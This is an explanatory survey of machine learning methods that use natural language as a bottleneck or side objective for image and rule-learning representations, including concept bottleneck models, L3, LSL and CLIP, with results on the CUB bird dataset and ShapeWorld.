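# Natural language as a bottleneck and a training signal for machine representations

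## What it means to represent a task in words

Several families of machine learning methods use ordinary language to shape, label or replace the numbers inside a neural network. By default, those numbers form long lists that nobody can read, even when the network's answers are excellent. Researchers who add language usually want a system that people can inspect and correct. Many also hope that its categories will be closer to human ones and therefore work better on new cases. A method may provide only some of these benefits, depending largely on where in the system it uses language.

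A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable values called parameters, and the list of numbers it produces for a given photograph is its activation. The encoder is the part of the network that turns raw pixels into a compact summary, called the representation, which the network uses to make its later decisions. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, over many examples, to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are wrong and low when they are right. Training does not require any single number in the representation to stand for a concept, meaning a property or category that people can name and recognise, such as "red wing".

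### Two hundred species of bird

Naming the species of a bird in a photograph is a task that illustrates the options. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Some species, including many sparrows, look almost the same even to expert bird watchers, while birds of a single species vary with pose, light and background. The 2011 baseline system named the right species for 10.3% of the uncropped photographs. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026) reports 90.3% for a vision transformer, now a standard kind of image network.

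CUB is popular for research on language because its photographs come with many attribute labels and written descriptions. Wah and colleagues took a vocabulary of 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as beak shape or belly colour (which alone has 15 options), and paid crowdworkers marked them on every photograph. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that these labels are noisy, because a single worker with no expertise in birds supplied each one, and where one worker saw a red belly another saw a "rufous" one. They therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. The vote reduces the noise but gives every bird of a species the same attributes, even though males, females and young birds often differ. Other researchers later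 collected ten free-text descriptions of each photograph from crowdworkers, who described the bird without reference to its species.

### Where the words can enter

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, used such descriptions as a side objective, an extra training target that the finished system does not need. Their training minimises a sum:

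total loss = classification loss + λ × description loss

The factor λ sets the weight of the description loss, which measures how poorly a second network, the decoder, reproduces the description of a species from the encoder's numbers. If those numbers don't encode belly colour, the decoder cannot produce "red belly" and the loss stays high, so training leads the encoder to include belly colour in the representation. Mu and colleagues discard the decoder after training.

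A side objective puts almost no constraints on the representation. The representation must contain enough information to recover the description, but it can also contain other information, and the model's answer may depend on that. The trained model doesn't output any words, but it can be accurate. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained an image-only network on CUB to imitate a "teacher" network that also received the human-written descriptions. The image-only network reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for the teacher.

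In the concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues, one layer of the network has one number for each named concept on a list, and each number is trained to predict its concept. For CUB, the layer holds 112 scores, one for each attribute, and a simple classifier computes the species from those scores alone. This reduces a photograph of 268,203 numbers (299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values each) to 112. Even so, the version with both parts trained together got 80.1% of species right, against 82.5% for the same kind of network without concept training. The path from pixels to scores is still an ordinary unreadable network. Each score is also a number with decimals, so it may carry more information than its concept's name describes, which researchers call leakage.

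In a language bottleneck, text is the only route from the input to the answer. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), an image-to-text model generates five captions for each photograph. A program then replaces any species or family names with a neutral phrase, and a separate text classifier, which never receives the pixels, predicts the species. It gets 76.92% on CUB, compared with 84.25% and 86.73% for the two best image-based concept models in the paper's comparison. Words constrain the system most tightly in this design, but only where one network passes text to the other. The captioning model still selects what to mention through activations that aren't words, and the classifier turns the caption back into vectors. A caption can also be false. Text can also describe a whole category instead of a single photograph, as in *Learning with Latent Language*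 (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017), where the model judges every new image against one sentence.

These percentages don't isolate how much accuracy a system loses by relying on words, because the systems span seven years and use different image networks. Caltech, which hosts the photographs, also warns that CUB's test images may overlap with the images used to pretrain those networks.

### Readable, faithful, editable, human-aligned

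People who ask whether such a system is interpretable may mean any of four properties. A representation is readable when a person can tell what it states by looking at it. It is faithful when its words describe what the computation uses, editable when changing the words changes the answer accordingly, and human-aligned when it groups and separates things much as people do. A representation can lack any one of these properties and still have the other three.

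Suppose a system passes the phrase "buff supercilium" to its classifier. The classifier relies on the feature the phrase names, removing the phrase changes the answer, and the system applies the phrase to the same birds an ornithologist would. A newcomer still cannot understand it without learning that a supercilium is the stripe above a bird's eye. Readability therefore depends on the reader, though even the ornithologist could not understand a table of 112 scores without column headings.

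Suppose a unit labeled "webbed feet" actually responds to water in the background. Anyone can read the label, and setting the unit's score to zero moves the answer away from gulls. Because water birds mostly sit near water, the unit also sorts the photographs much as a person would. But the label is not faithful, because the computation uses water rather than feet. Koh and colleagues tested for this reliance on background by pasting each species onto its own type of scenery for training and shuffling the sceneries for the test. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the test photographs wrong. The jointly trained concept bottleneck got 48.2% wrong, which is clearly better but still more than twice its error on the original photographs.

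A description can be accurate without being editable. A researcher can fit a small extra program, called a probe, that reads attributes off a finished network's activations and prints "red belly" beside a photograph of a robin. Even if the description is clear and true, and the network relies on belly colour and groups birds as people do, correcting a wrong description doesn't change the network's answer, because the network doesn't use the description to identify the species. Koh and colleagues note the same limit when a network learns to produce descriptions as a side objective, since it predicts the description and the species along separate paths. In a language bottleneck, the classifier predicts the species from the description, so an edit can change the prediction. Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 species that their system most often got wrong and added to each caption one phrase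 typical of the true species. Accuracy on those photographs rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. Choosing the phrase required knowing the right answer, so the test shows that the words affect the classifier's predictions but is weaker evidence of what a user's corrections would achieve.

A system might also classify birds using the sentence "the beak takes up less than 2% of the picture". The sentence is plain English, the classifier may really use it, and changing it may change the answer. But it would group a distant pelican with a warbler in close-up and separate two photographs of the same pelican, which is not how people sort birds.

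Existing systems can have some of these properties without others. In the experiment behind *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants distinguish two kinds of sparrow with help from a system that displays features such as "white throat" and "striped chest", which they can switch on and off. They are told that the same combination of features may lead to different classifications, because the strength of each detection also matters. So the display is readable and editable, but it omits part of what the system uses to classify the bird. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested a range of concept bottleneck models on CUB and other image collections. They found that a model can identify both concepts and species accurately even when its scores draw on the wrong part of the image. High accuracy on both is therefore not enough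 to show that the labels are faithful.

### Why words might help

Andreas and colleagues point out that it is much easier to tell someone "left of the circle" than to convey "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column", where saturation is the vividness of a colour. For a program that receives pixels, though, the saturation is if anything simpler to compute. They argue that what is easy to say reveals which abstractions people find useful for dealing with the world. The philosopher J. L. Austin had made the general case in 1957, writing that the common stock of words "embodies all the distinctions men have found worth drawing" and that these have survived a test many generations long. He confined the claim to ordinary and practical matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) reproduces the passage.

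The argument has most force in few-shot learning, where a system must learn a new task from a handful of examples. Given one photograph each of five species, a great many rules will separate them perfectly: belly colour, but also the shade of the sky, the tilt of the branch, or the brightness of some corner. All of these rules bring the loss on the five photographs to zero, and most of them fail on the sixth. A learner that considers only rules expressible in a short English phrase discards most of the accidents before it starts. Statisticians call such an advance preference a prior. Andreas and colleagues add that words combine, so that a small vocabulary covers a huge number of rules, and that a system can pick up their meaning from captions. Nobody can write by hand a program that recognises a small dog. Mu and colleagues give the bird version. Someone who has learned that a robin has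 a red belly and brown feathers knows what to check on a seagull, even if nobody describes the seagull. (Psychologists have tested related ideas about labels on people.)

Words filter out accidental features that nobody would name, but they let through those that people often name in a short phrase, such as "against a blue sky."

Koh and colleagues offer some early evidence on when the prior helps. In grading the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, a concept bottleneck that used concepts such as bone spurs needed only about a quarter of the training data to match an ordinary network. On CUB, the bird dataset, the advantage was slight and appeared only when photographs were scarce. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists use these concepts to assign the arthritis grade, whereas CUB's 112 attributes do not define a bird's species.

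### Features without names

Austin also warned that "fact is richer than diction", and bird identification is an example. Experienced birders often identify a species at a glance from what they call its jizz, an overall impression of shape, posture and movement that they struggle to break down into parts. Parikh and Grauman (2011) were early to describe this difficulty for image recognition, writing that an attribute's nameability and its ability to separate the classes "appear to be at odds". An expert's list of the attributes that best describe a set of categories may still miss the subtle visual differences that distinguish them.

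Networks that learn from images without words lend this some support. DINOv2, an image network trained without human labels, summarises a photograph in 384 numbers, and a classifier using these numbers reaches 87.73% accuracy on CUB, as *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) reports. Compressing the summary lowered accuracy for all six networks in that comparison, which suggests that the differences between species are spread across many small features. This evidence is indirect because the compression did not involve words. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence that training image features to match text can blur fine distinctions when the text and the images differ in their level of detail. For example, captioning two kinds of sparrow "a small brown bird" does not train a network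 to distinguish them.

Some features lack a name because no person has noticed them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and they argue that humans still have no concept for whatever general pattern lay behind it. They think that more capable machines will widen this gap between machine and human concepts, and they propose coining new words for the machine concepts. Useful words, in their account, are specific enough to be informative but general enough to apply more than once. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a longer description in existing words might also work, but a paragraph is clumsy to use and does not combine with other words as a short name does.

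A concept that has no name can be given one. Researchers have extracted chess concepts new to human players from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. However, a model can explain a new word in readable text that still conveys a grouping no reader would recognise. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to a language model, trained each on examples of a concept, and asked the model to explain them. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to a person but have a similar effect on the model's behaviour.

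How much a model loses when a feature has no name depends on the design. With a side objective it loses little, because the vector can hold the feature alongside the ones that the descriptions mention. A concept bottleneck has no slot for the feature, so the feature is either lost or encoded in small variations in another concept's score. A language bottleneck can in principle describe the feature at length, provided that the captioning model detects it.

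## Learning a task by searching for a sentence that describes it

In their method, learning with latent language (L3), Andreas and colleagues first trained a network to follow descriptions. To learn each new task from a handful of examples, they kept the network's parameters fixed and searched for an English sentence that described the task.

### Two networks and a search

L3 starts from a stock of old tasks that already have written descriptions. It uses them to train an interpreter, f(x; η, w), which takes an input x and a description w and outputs a prediction. The symbol η stands for the interpreter's parameters, which all tasks share. Training solves this problem:

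find the η that minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L( f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ )

Here i indexes the old tasks, j indexes the examples in each task, y is the right answer, and L is the loss. In the image experiment, f turns the picture and the sentence into vectors and uses them to compute the probability that the sentence fits the picture.

A new task comes with examples but no description. The parameters η are now settled, and the unknown is the sentence:

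find the w that minimises Σⱼ L( f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ )

Ordinary training can't find the sentence, because it works in small steps and "circle" can't change gradually into "square". There are also too many strings to try them all. Andreas and colleagues therefore use the old tasks to train a second network, the proposal model q, which takes examples as input and outputs a description. L3 samples sentences from q (10 in the image experiment, 100 in the others), scores each one with f on the new task's examples, and keeps the sentence with the lowest loss. It then classifies every new input with f and that sentence.

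Suppose four example images each contain a red circle above a square, among other shapes, and q produces three candidate sentences. The numbers in this table are invented. The middle columns give f's probability that the sentence fits each image, and the loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities.

| Candidate sentence | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Total loss |
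|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red circle is above a square | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| a red shape is above a green shape | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.06 |
| a circle is to the left of a square | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.24 |

L3 keeps the top sentence. If f gives a fifth image a probability of 0.85 under that sentence, the answer is yes. But if q had also produced "there is a shape", f might have given that sentence 0.99 on all four images. It would have won with a loss of 0.04, and L3 would then have accepted nearly every new image. When all the examples are positive, the loss doesn't penalise vagueness. L3 depends on q to avoid such sentences, and q mostly does because it imitates training captions that each relate two objects.

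### What the search gained

The image experiment used ShapeWorld, a collection of artificial scenes with machine-written captions that draw on only 30 words. The learner received four images that fit a hidden caption and had to decide whether a fifth fit it too. In the string-editing experiment, the learner received five words altered by a hidden rule, such as replacing every "o" with "un", and had to apply the same rule to a sixth. Crowdworkers wrote the descriptions of these rules.

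| Method | ShapeWorld, % correct | String editing, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess / word left unchanged | 50 | 18 |
| Multitask: a learned vector per task in place of a sentence | 59 | 50 |
| Meta-learning: predicts directly from the examples | 64 | 62 |
| Meta-learning with descriptions as a side objective | 64 | 59 |
| L3 | 70 | 76 |
| L3 given the true description | 78 | – |

Training the side-objective baseline on the same descriptions as L3 did not improve its results on either test set. However, Mu and colleagues later found that the bottleneck was unnecessary on ShapeWorld.

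On string-editing validation data, L3 scored 66% with a single sentence from q, the same as meta-learning, and 80% with 100 sentences to choose from. Describing the task in a sentence therefore didn't help by itself. The improvement came from checking many sentences against the examples.

A program had generated the editing rules, so Andreas and colleagues could also train L3 on regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns. That version scored 76%, below the 80% for human sentences, perhaps because the variety in people's wording made the network less likely to memorise particular strings. L3's own sentences also did better than crowdworkers' descriptions of the same rules (75%), some of which said in effect that the writer had no idea what the rule was. Given the true regular expression, L3 scored 88%, and searching for a regular expression and then running it exactly gave 90%.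 English is the weaker choice when a task has an exact notation and a program that executes it.

The third experiment was a treasure hunt in which an agent learned from rewards. The treasure always lay at the same offset from some landmark, for instance one square to the right of a triangle, but the maps differed and the agent didn't know the landmark or the offset. q had no examples to describe, so it generated plausible instructions. The agent tried 100 of them over 1,000 games, kept the one that earned the most reward, and then fine-tuned its behaviour. Its reward was low during the trials, jumped above the multitask agent's once it had chosen an instruction, and rose further with fine-tuning. Even a random instruction sends the agent to a place where treasure could be, whereas random parameters mostly make it wander.

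### Right answers from wrong sentences

Andreas and colleagues report that the sentences L3 chose on ShapeWorld "rarely match the ground truth". In one case the hidden caption was "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse". L3 chose "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" and still classified the fifth image correctly. Four images often fit several captions, and a partly correct caption can be enough to classify a fifth. In a string-editing task, L3 found the correct rule, "change all o to u n", but misapplied it, turning "regulation" into "regulatinun" instead of "regulatiunn".

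Andreas and colleagues present L3 as more interpretable than its rivals, and in one respect it is, because users can edit the sentence that the model uses in every prediction. Replacing that sentence with the true caption raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. But the sentence is only the model's best guess about the task, so a user who reads it as the rule will often be misled. It also doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. Even with the true caption, the interpreter misjudged 22% of images of four or five coloured shapes, which a person with the same caption would rarely do. The network evidently applies phrases such as "to the right of" differently from people. A direct test would be to give people the chosen sentence and measure how often their answers on new images agree with the model's.

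### Keeping several sentences

When several sentences fit the examples, a system can keep all of them and let them vote. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, did this with Bayes' rule:

p(C | x₁, …, x_K) ∝ p(C) × p(x₁ | C) × … × p(x_K | C)

C is a sentence, and the left side is its probability after K examples. The prior p(C) is its probability before any examples, and each remaining factor is a likelihood, the probability of one example if the sentence is true. A language model proposes up to about 100 sentences, and another model translates each into a short Python program that tests whether an item fits the sentence. The system then predicts by a vote weighted by each sentence's probability given the examples.

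In one of Ellis's experiments, the learner is told that 16, 8, 2 and 64 belong to a hidden set of numbers up to 100. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit. Ellis's likelihood treats the examples, apart from a little noise, as random draws from the set, so each has probability 1/50 under "even numbers" and 1/7 under "powers of two" (counting 1). Over four examples, that favours "powers of two" by a factor of (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600. The likelihood therefore penalises vague descriptions, which L3 doesn't do when it has only positive examples.

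Ellis also fitted the prior to human judgments, so that sentences people find natural start with a higher probability. On 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's answers on held-out data, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. It also reproduced a human mistake on one concept. The target was the largest object, provided it was blue, but both people and the model seem to have learned to pick the largest blue object. Some of this resemblance is expected because the model was trained on human answers. The number experiment is a better test of what English contributes. When Ellis wrote the hypotheses in Python instead, the model fit people's answers significantly worse, even with a fitted prior. Ellis limits the approach to abstract concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30" and excludes perceptual ones such as "dog".

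*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that researchers can only query. It keeps a weighted set of complete hypotheses in English and computes each hypothesis's likelihood by comparing the model's predictions under it with the known answers. For a new input, it combines the predictions under all the hypotheses according to their weights.

### A pretrained model as proposer and interpreter

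L3 required training both of its networks on hundreds or thousands of described tasks, and its sentences could use only words from those descriptions. A large language model can already write and follow descriptions, so a developer doesn't need to collect these tasks or train on them. Early experiments with such models showed that finding a correct sentence and applying it were still difficult.

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles from ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden transformation, which the solver must apply to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote 64 sentences per puzzle describing the possible transformation, condensed them to eight, and turned each into eight Python programs, which it revised after running them on the examples. This method solved 30% of the puzzles, compared with 23% when GPT-4 wrote programs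 without sentences and 17% when it answered directly. For 51 of the 100 puzzles, none of the 64 sentences was correct. When people wrote the sentences, GPT-4 solved 45% of the puzzles by turning them into Python programs and 19% by applying them itself.

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, found the same weakness with GPT-4's own rules. In a small artificial language, a conventional parser applying those rules solved more than 80% of the tasks completely, while GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied them itself. Written rules still made the answers more consistent. On puzzles about lists of numbers, GPT-4 answering directly got 65.1% of items right, but every item right in only 39.6% of tasks. When it wrote one rule per task and the rule was run as a program, the figures rose to 71.2% and 61.2%.

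By 2025, models had become much better at following instructions. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes replacing Python with English because the transformations in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, were too awkward to write as code. The language model Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle, and other copies of Grok-4 apply each set to the examples. If none works perfectly, the system revises the best five individually and then combines them into five more. This is essentially L3's search with revision added and a single pretrained model as both q and f. The system scored 79.6% on the original ARC and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

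Scores have risen steeply since, but it is uncertain whether they reflect learning from examples alone. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named ARC's colours when the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's training data probably included a lot of ARC data.

Finding the right sentence remained difficult in 2025. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, ran Wang and colleagues' procedure on 100 list puzzles, adding one example at a time, and used a language model to judge the sentences. At least one of the 64 sentences was correct in 46.4% of trials, but the condensing step then lost the correct sentence in about a quarter of those trials. The programs still gave the right answer in 62.0% of trials. Even where every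 sentence was wrong, 37% of the programs were right. The model that writes the programs also receives the examples and the error messages, so it can work out the rule without the sentence. Such a system is not strictly a language bottleneck, and its sentence may not have influenced the answer. A developer who wants the answer to depend on the sentence can withhold the examples from whatever applies it, as Qiu and colleagues did.

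### Verbal rules for an agent

The treasure hunt used complete instructions, but many skills can be put into words only in part. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, had an agent learn by trial and error and, at intervals, gave a language model its most and least successful attempts and asked what rule led to high rewards. The agent continues learning with a preference for actions that fit the rule. When it estimates future reward, it assumes that its next action will be the a that maximises

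Q(s, a) + λ log π(a | s, rule)

Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the reward for action a in situation s, π is the probability that a language model reading the rule would choose a, and λ sets the rule's influence. Despite the name, the agent does not rely on words alone, because Q also stores what it has learned from experience.

That second route was necessary in a maze where coloured cells hinted at the way, red for south and blue for north then east. All the final rules included the hint for red, and 60% included the one for blue. The rules didn't speed up learning in the original maze, but in a new maze with the same colour code, the agent with the rules learned faster than agents without them. The language model following the final rules by itself never reached the goal in the time allowed. Among 50 students who had to solve a new maze, those given a rule needed fewer steps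 than those given a map of the best moves through a similar maze.

A signalling game gives more direct evidence that words make a system favour human conventions. One agent sends a number to tell another which ball to pick, and any consistent code earns full reward. People prefer the obvious code, in which 1 means ball 1. Agents without rules settled on arbitrary codes, while agents with self-generated rules converged on the human one. When Srivastava and colleagues fixed the sender to a scrambled code, the receiver learned that code too, and its rule became a list of the scrambled pairs. Evidence could therefore override the preference for the human code.

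The rules depend on comparing good attempts with bad ones. When the language model saw only successes, it picked up incidental features, such as mentioning what a bird was doing when only its colour affected the reward. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that a fluent rule may lead people to trust it wrongly where safety is at stake.

### Correct rules that people would not choose

A sentence can fit every example and give the right answer without being the rule a person would see. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for both a rule and an answer on 480 simple ARC-like puzzles. In one puzzle, the solver must output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest colour codes and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. OpenAI's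 o3 did slightly better than people on the puzzles, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, against about 7% for people. The models received grids of numbers while people saw pictures, which may account for part of the gap, and about 19% of the human rules were too unclear to classify. Still, the result shows that requiring rules to be written in English filters out fewer unintended ones than it might seem to. English has ready phrases for "middle", but it can also express "second smallest colour code", and a capable model can find such rules if they fit.

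The pattern reversed when the models received pictures. With programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%, often because it misread the image. Judging o3 by its grids alone would underestimate how many of the rules it had found.

Tests from 2026 find that stating a task's rules well and performing the task well are related but separable. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the hidden rule better also tended to play more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models may succeed by recalling similar examples without working out the rule. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) gave models problems from the linguistics olympiad, where contestants must infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few sentences and explain it. The strongest models reached medal-level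 scores, but they sometimes gave contradictory explanations of the same feature in different parts of one problem and tended to miss broad patterns that some human contestants described correctly.

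## Training a network to predict descriptions it will not need later

L3 may have beaten meta-learning because it used a sentence to classify images, or because learning to predict sentences had improved its image features. Mu and colleagues tested these explanations with language-shaped learning (LSL), which trains a network to predict descriptions as a side objective but never uses them to classify.

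### How the description loss reaches the image features

LSL trains on many small tasks. Each has N classes with K example images, called support images, and some further query images to classify. The encoder f turns every image into a vector, and the average of a class's support vectors is its prototype:

cₙ = (1/K) Σₖ f(xₙₖ)

The more similar a query image's vector is to a prototype, the more probable that class becomes (s is the similarity):

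p(n | x) = exp( s(cₙ, f(x)) ) / Σₘ exp( s(cₘ, f(x)) )

The classification loss adds up −log p(correct class | x) over the query images. For the description loss, LSL averages the support and query images of each class into a fuller prototype, c̃ₙ. The decoder g, a small language model, computes from this prototype how probable each description w of the class is:

description loss = −Σₙ Σ_w log g(w | c̃ₙ)

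Training minimises the weighted sum of the two losses. Mu and colleagues used validation tasks to choose the weight λ, which was 20 for ShapeWorld and 5 for birds. At test time, the model does not use g and only compares vectors with prototypes.

Suppose a training task contains robins, which have red bellies, and goldfinches, which have yellow ones. The robins happen to perch against bright sky and the goldfinches among dark leaves, so an encoder can separate them by belly colour or by brightness. But the decoder has to describe all the training species, and brightness is unrelated to belly colour across those species. If the encoder captures only brightness, the decoder can only predict "red" at the word's overall frequency. In this invented example, the description loss covers only the word "red".

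| Encoder's main feature | Probability of right species | Probability of "red" for robins | Classification loss | Description loss | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 8.15 |
| Belly colour | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

The classification loss is the same for both encoders, so only the description loss favours encoding belly colour. It doesn't remove brightness, though, since a real-valued vector can encode both features.

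### The sentence was unnecessary

Mu and colleagues compared LSL with L3 and with the same prototype model trained without language. Their ShapeWorld scores are lower than those of Andreas and colleagues, who used a test set a quarter of the size. They split the CUB bird dataset into 100 species for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. Each test task provides one photograph of each of five new species, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

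| Method | ShapeWorld, % | ShapeWorld, small network trained from scratch, % | Birds, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| L3 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 54.0 |
| LSL | 67.3 | 63.3 | 61.2 |

On ShapeWorld, learning to predict the sentence helped, but classifying through it added no measurable benefit, since the difference between L3 and LSL is within the margin of error. In the middle column, where the network had no earlier training on photographs, the model without language scored barely above chance.

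On birds, L3 did worse than a model that used no language. L3 generates a description of an unfamiliar species from one photograph and then classifies by that description, so errors in the description carry over into the classification. Its decoder was trained on only 20 captions per species, and its output contained factual errors and garbled phrases. LSL's decoder writes no better, but LSL doesn't use its output to classify. When Mu and colleagues varied the number of captions from 1 to 60 per species, LSL gained little beyond 20, while L3 needed far more than 20 even to approach the model without language. LSL also ran up to 50 times faster than L3.

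These results seem to contradict Andreas and colleagues, whose side-objective baseline gained nothing from descriptions. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to that baseline's use of separate encoders for support and query images. Only the support encoder learned to predict descriptions, and the query encoder overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training images that didn't carry over to new ones. LSL uses a single encoder for both, so the descriptions influence how it represents support and query images alike. A developer who adds a description loss should therefore check that it reaches every part of the network that classifies new inputs.

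LSL gains accuracy but, like any method that uses descriptions only as a side objective, it produces no sentence that a user could edit to change the answer.

### Which parts of a description help

To find out what in the descriptions was useful, Mu and colleagues damaged them in four ways and retrained LSL each time.

On both datasets, keeping only the colour words or removing only the colour words helped less than using the full text. The encoder was therefore learning from both colours and other properties, such as shape and size.

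Shuffling the words within each caption hurt performance on the bird dataset but had little effect on ShapeWorld. The ShapeWorld result is surprising because its captions describe spatial relations, and shuffling "a red circle is above a square" removes the information about which shape is on top. Mu and colleagues suggest that the model can often infer the relation from the images once it has identified the relevant shapes. Word order may matter for birds because it shows whether "red" describes the belly or the crown.

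Mu and colleagues swapped whole captions between tasks, so that the captions were fluent but described the wrong thing. This lowered LSL's accuracy on ShapeWorld, but on birds LSL did no worse than the model without language. They conclude that language is more important for ShapeWorld. Another possible reason is that bird captions resemble one another, so a caption from another task is often partly true.

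The training text may not need to be sentences. Mu and colleagues expect that a list of attributes would bring similar gains, but they prefer sentences because people write them naturally and nobody has to decide beforehand which attributes matter.

### Same accuracy, different evidence

The accuracy gain on birds can disappear with a stronger image network. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) started with a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained one copy to caption CUB photographs and another to name the species, removed the caption decoder, then trained both copies to name the species. The captioning copy reached 84.7% accuracy and the other 85.7%.

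Kibria and Lafond compared the two copies using saliency maps, which estimate how much each region of a photograph contributes to the answer. The background received less weight in the captioning copy than in the other (61% against 69% by one method, 56% against 61% by a second). The captioning copy also put relatively more weight on annotated parts such as the beak and wing. The background also received less weight on photographs of pets and with a larger encoder, though one method then found almost no difference (68.0% against 68.7%).

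The gap is modest and may not come entirely from the captions. The copy that never captioned trained on species names in both stages, so it had longer to learn which backgrounds go with which species. A third copy, trained on species names only in the second stage, would have tested this. The captioning copy also lost more confidence than the other one when Kibria and Lafond masked the regions its maps ranked as unimportant, which suggests those maps missed some of what it used.

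### Matching captions to images

Writing out a caption word by word is one way to learn from it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match captions with images instead, and its makers trained it on 400 million pairs. The method is called contrastive learning, and each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of N images with their captions.
2. Turn each image into a vector z with an image encoder and each caption into a vector t of the same length with a text encoder.
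3. Compute the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives an N × N table with the true pairs on the diagonal.
4. Adjust both encoders to raise the diagonal relative to the rest.

For image i the loss is

−log [ exp( sim(zᵢ, tᵢ)/τ ) / Σₖ exp( sim(zᵢ, tₖ)/τ ) ]

where τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. CLIP averages this with the same loss computed for each caption across all the images. Suppose a robin photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption, 0.6 to a goldfinch caption and 0.1 to a teapot caption. With τ = 0.1, its own caption gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both bird captions read "a bird on a branch", the probability cannot exceed 0.5, and the loss cannot fall below 0.69 however good the image encoder is. If the rest of the batch is teapots, "bird" alone is enough to find the match, and the encoder has no need to register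 the red belly. LSL's decoder, by contrast, has to predict every word.

Developers can discard CLIP's text encoder after training and use only the image features, as with any side objective. They can also keep it and classify images without further training, by writing a caption such as "a photo of a robin" for each class and choosing the caption whose encoding is closest to the image's.

### When captions beat more images

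CLIP outperformed earlier image-only models, but it also differed from them in training data and many aspects of design. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) isolated the captions' contribution by comparing CLIP with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two versions of the same photograph, each altered in ways such as cropping or recolouring. They gave both methods the same images, image network and alterations. They then froze the features, trained a simple classifier on them for each of 12 other recognition tasks, and averaged the accuracy.

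On COCO, a collection of about 120,000 photographs with careful human captions, SimCLR averaged 56.0% and CLIP 57.5%. Each COCO photograph has five captions, and picking one at random at each training step raised CLIP's average to 61.3%. Most of CLIP's advantage over SimCLR therefore came from varied wordings of the same content, which may keep the encoder from relying on one person's phrasing.

Captions from the web were much less reliable. With 100,000 photographs from Flickr, where the caption is whatever title the owner posted, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. CLIP did worse than SimCLR with fewer than roughly 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions (filtered web text) or 500,000 from Flickr. CLIP did better above those sizes, and Santurkar and colleagues did not close the gap by giving SimCLR extra images.

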